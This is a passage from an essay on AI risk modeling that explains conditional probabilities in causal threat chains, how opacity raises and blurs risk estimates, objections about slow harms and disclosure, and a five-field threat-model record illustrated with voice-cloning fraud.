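Opacity may also affect the first step. If the developer could read the agent's rules, it might find half of the faulty ones before release. The risk from a transparent agent would then be 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5%, and opacity would have quadrupled that risk by doubling the probability at two steps.

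Each factor has to be conditional on the steps before it. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where P(B | A) means the chance of B if A has happened. The staff may miss only 5% of all wrong payments, because most are typing errors that look odd. The agent's wrong payments look normal, and the staff miss 20% of them. Anyone who used the general figure of 5% would get 0.25%, a quarter of the correct result.

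Most current risk models make the related mistake of treating their estimates as independent, although this is rarely justified, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on a workshop with 22 experts. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

For example, suppose an attack has two steps. A weak model would succeed at each step 10% of the time and a strong one 50% of the time, and analysts think the model is equally likely to be weak or strong. The weak model would complete both steps 1% of the time and the strong one 25% of the time, so the overall chance is 13%. Multiplying the average chance of success at each step, 30%, gives only 9%. That is too low because success at the first step is evidence that the model is strong, which raises the chance of success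 at the second from 30% to about 43%.

Opacity also makes the factors harder to estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its parts, whereas the decision-making of modern AI systems is opaque and often changes. If nobody could inspect the payment agent, its chance of having a faulty rule might be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. With the other two factors at 0.1 and 0.2, the product could range from 0.2% to 1.8%. This uncertainty about the risk would exist even if the agent worked perfectly.

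Some people would object that opacity can be a wrong in itself, for instance when a bank refuses someone a loan and can't give a reason. A chain can also record this case, with the refusal as the event, the applicant's lost chance to contest a mistake as the harm, and opacity as the condition that caused the harm.

### Slow harms, endless chains and secrets

Causal chains describe break-ins and poisonings better than gradual change. Chin concedes that no single event triggers the harm in the environmental row, since emissions build up continuously. Li and colleagues found the same limitation in incident databases, which define an incident as a single event and so mostly miss harms that accumulate. Jackson and colleagues limit their agenda to catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, leaving out labor displacement and algorithmic bias.

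The objection is fairly easy to answer for environmental harm. ISO 31000 defines an event to include a change in circumstances, so a company could record "a year of running on coal power" as the event and the resulting tonnes of carbon dioxide as the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues include accumulation among the ways a risk can pass from one step to the next.

Geopolitical risk is harder to trace because it involves feedback. Rivalry leads countries to spend more on AI, and the spending increases the rivalry. A chain can represent this by giving each year its own links, so that tension in 2027 raises spending in 2028, which raises tension in 2029. Jackson and colleagues consider this technically feasible, but it requires many more estimates and adds uncertainty. Chin recommends other methods for such cases, including one that maps how the parts of a system control each other. A geopolitical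 chain is useful for illustrating how things could go wrong, but multiplying its probabilities would not give a reliable estimate.

A second objection is that there are too many chains. Five actors, six capabilities, eight events and five harms allow 5 × 6 × 8 × 5 = 1,200 combinations, and each could happen in several ways. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at the workshop that the field will need many risk models and that this is "a feature rather than a problem to be solved". Their reasons are that different decisions need different models, and that agreement between models with different assumptions is reassuring. These are good reasons to model one threat in several ways, but they don't help a company choose which of the 1,200 threats to model.

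Wisakanto and colleagues propose sampling as a more practical approach. Assessors take one aspect of a system at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They will still miss some threats, so the workshop participants suggested that many current risk estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can be enough to decide which safeguard to buy first, but not to declare a system safe.

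Splitting a risk into more detailed chains can also hide it. Suppose a company accepts any chain with a yearly chance below 1%. A fraud with a 2% chance is over the limit, but if the company splits it into ten versions, one for each bank involved, each has a chance of about 0.2% and is accepted. Limits therefore have to apply to groups of chains that lead to the same kind of harm.

The third objection is that developers may have good reason to withhold the steps, even if they can safely name the attacker and the outcome. The workshop participants favored disclosure in tiers, with general findings for a wide audience and detailed scenarios and estimates for trusted technical bodies. Some also suggested that audiences could receive different threat models depending on their security clearance or legal mandate.

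Companies have legal as well as security reasons to stay silent about dangers. A company that describes a danger before it has a safeguard may be giving evidence to anyone who later sues it. The participants therefore proposed legal protection for companies that disclose in good faith, and an independent body to receive reports. They based the proposal on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because airlines hesitated to share data directly with regulators. It is unclear whether AI developers would use such a body.

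### The smallest useful record

Most organizations can compare their threat models using five fields, without six elements or an ontology. The example is a threat model that the voice-cloning company might publish.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor or cause | A person with no technical skill who wants money | Readers can't tell a swindler from a government |
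| Capability | Imitates a voice from a short public recording | Developers don't know what to test |
| Event | A phone call to an older relative with an urgent request | Nobody can see where a call-back or a warning would help |
| Harm and its size | The relative loses about €9,000 | Readers can't tell a scam from a national disaster |
| Assumed safeguards | The company checks consent before it clones a voice | Estimates for different situations look comparable |

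For an accident, the first field would contain a mistake or a faulty design instead of a person. The size of the harm can be a range, and it should be recorded with the number of people affected, since 1,000 people losing €9 each is a different problem from one person losing €9,000.

The last field prevents a common misunderstanding. Suppose two companies estimate the chance that an attempt at the same fraud succeeds. One says 5%, assuming no safeguards, and the other says 0.5%, assuming a consent check that stops 90% of attempts. The estimates agree, because 5% × 0.1 = 0.5%, but without the stated assumptions they would seem to differ by a factor of ten.

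Opacity belongs in this field too. A company that relies on its staff to catch an agent's mistakes assumes that they can understand what the agent did, and it should state that assumption.

Probability isn't among the five, because two companies can mean the same threat and disagree about how likely it is. A company that wants to estimate yearly losses has to add how often people try and how often they succeed. Jackson and colleagues describe models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that estimate AI's effect on four quantities: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance that each step succeeds, and the size of the harm. For the cloned-voice fraud, 100 callers who each make 50 calls, succeed 2% of the time and take €9,000 would cause

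100 × 50 × 0.02 × €9,000 = €900,000

in losses a year. If better cloning doubled the number of callers, the calls per caller and the success rate, the losses would rise eightfold to €7.2 million, although no single victim would lose more than before.

Records also go out of date. The workshop participants wanted modelers to keep a list of the assumptions behind each estimate, with the evidence for them, and to revise a model after an important change, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack. If someone bypassed the consent check, the voice-cloning company could search the last field for every threat model that relies on that check.
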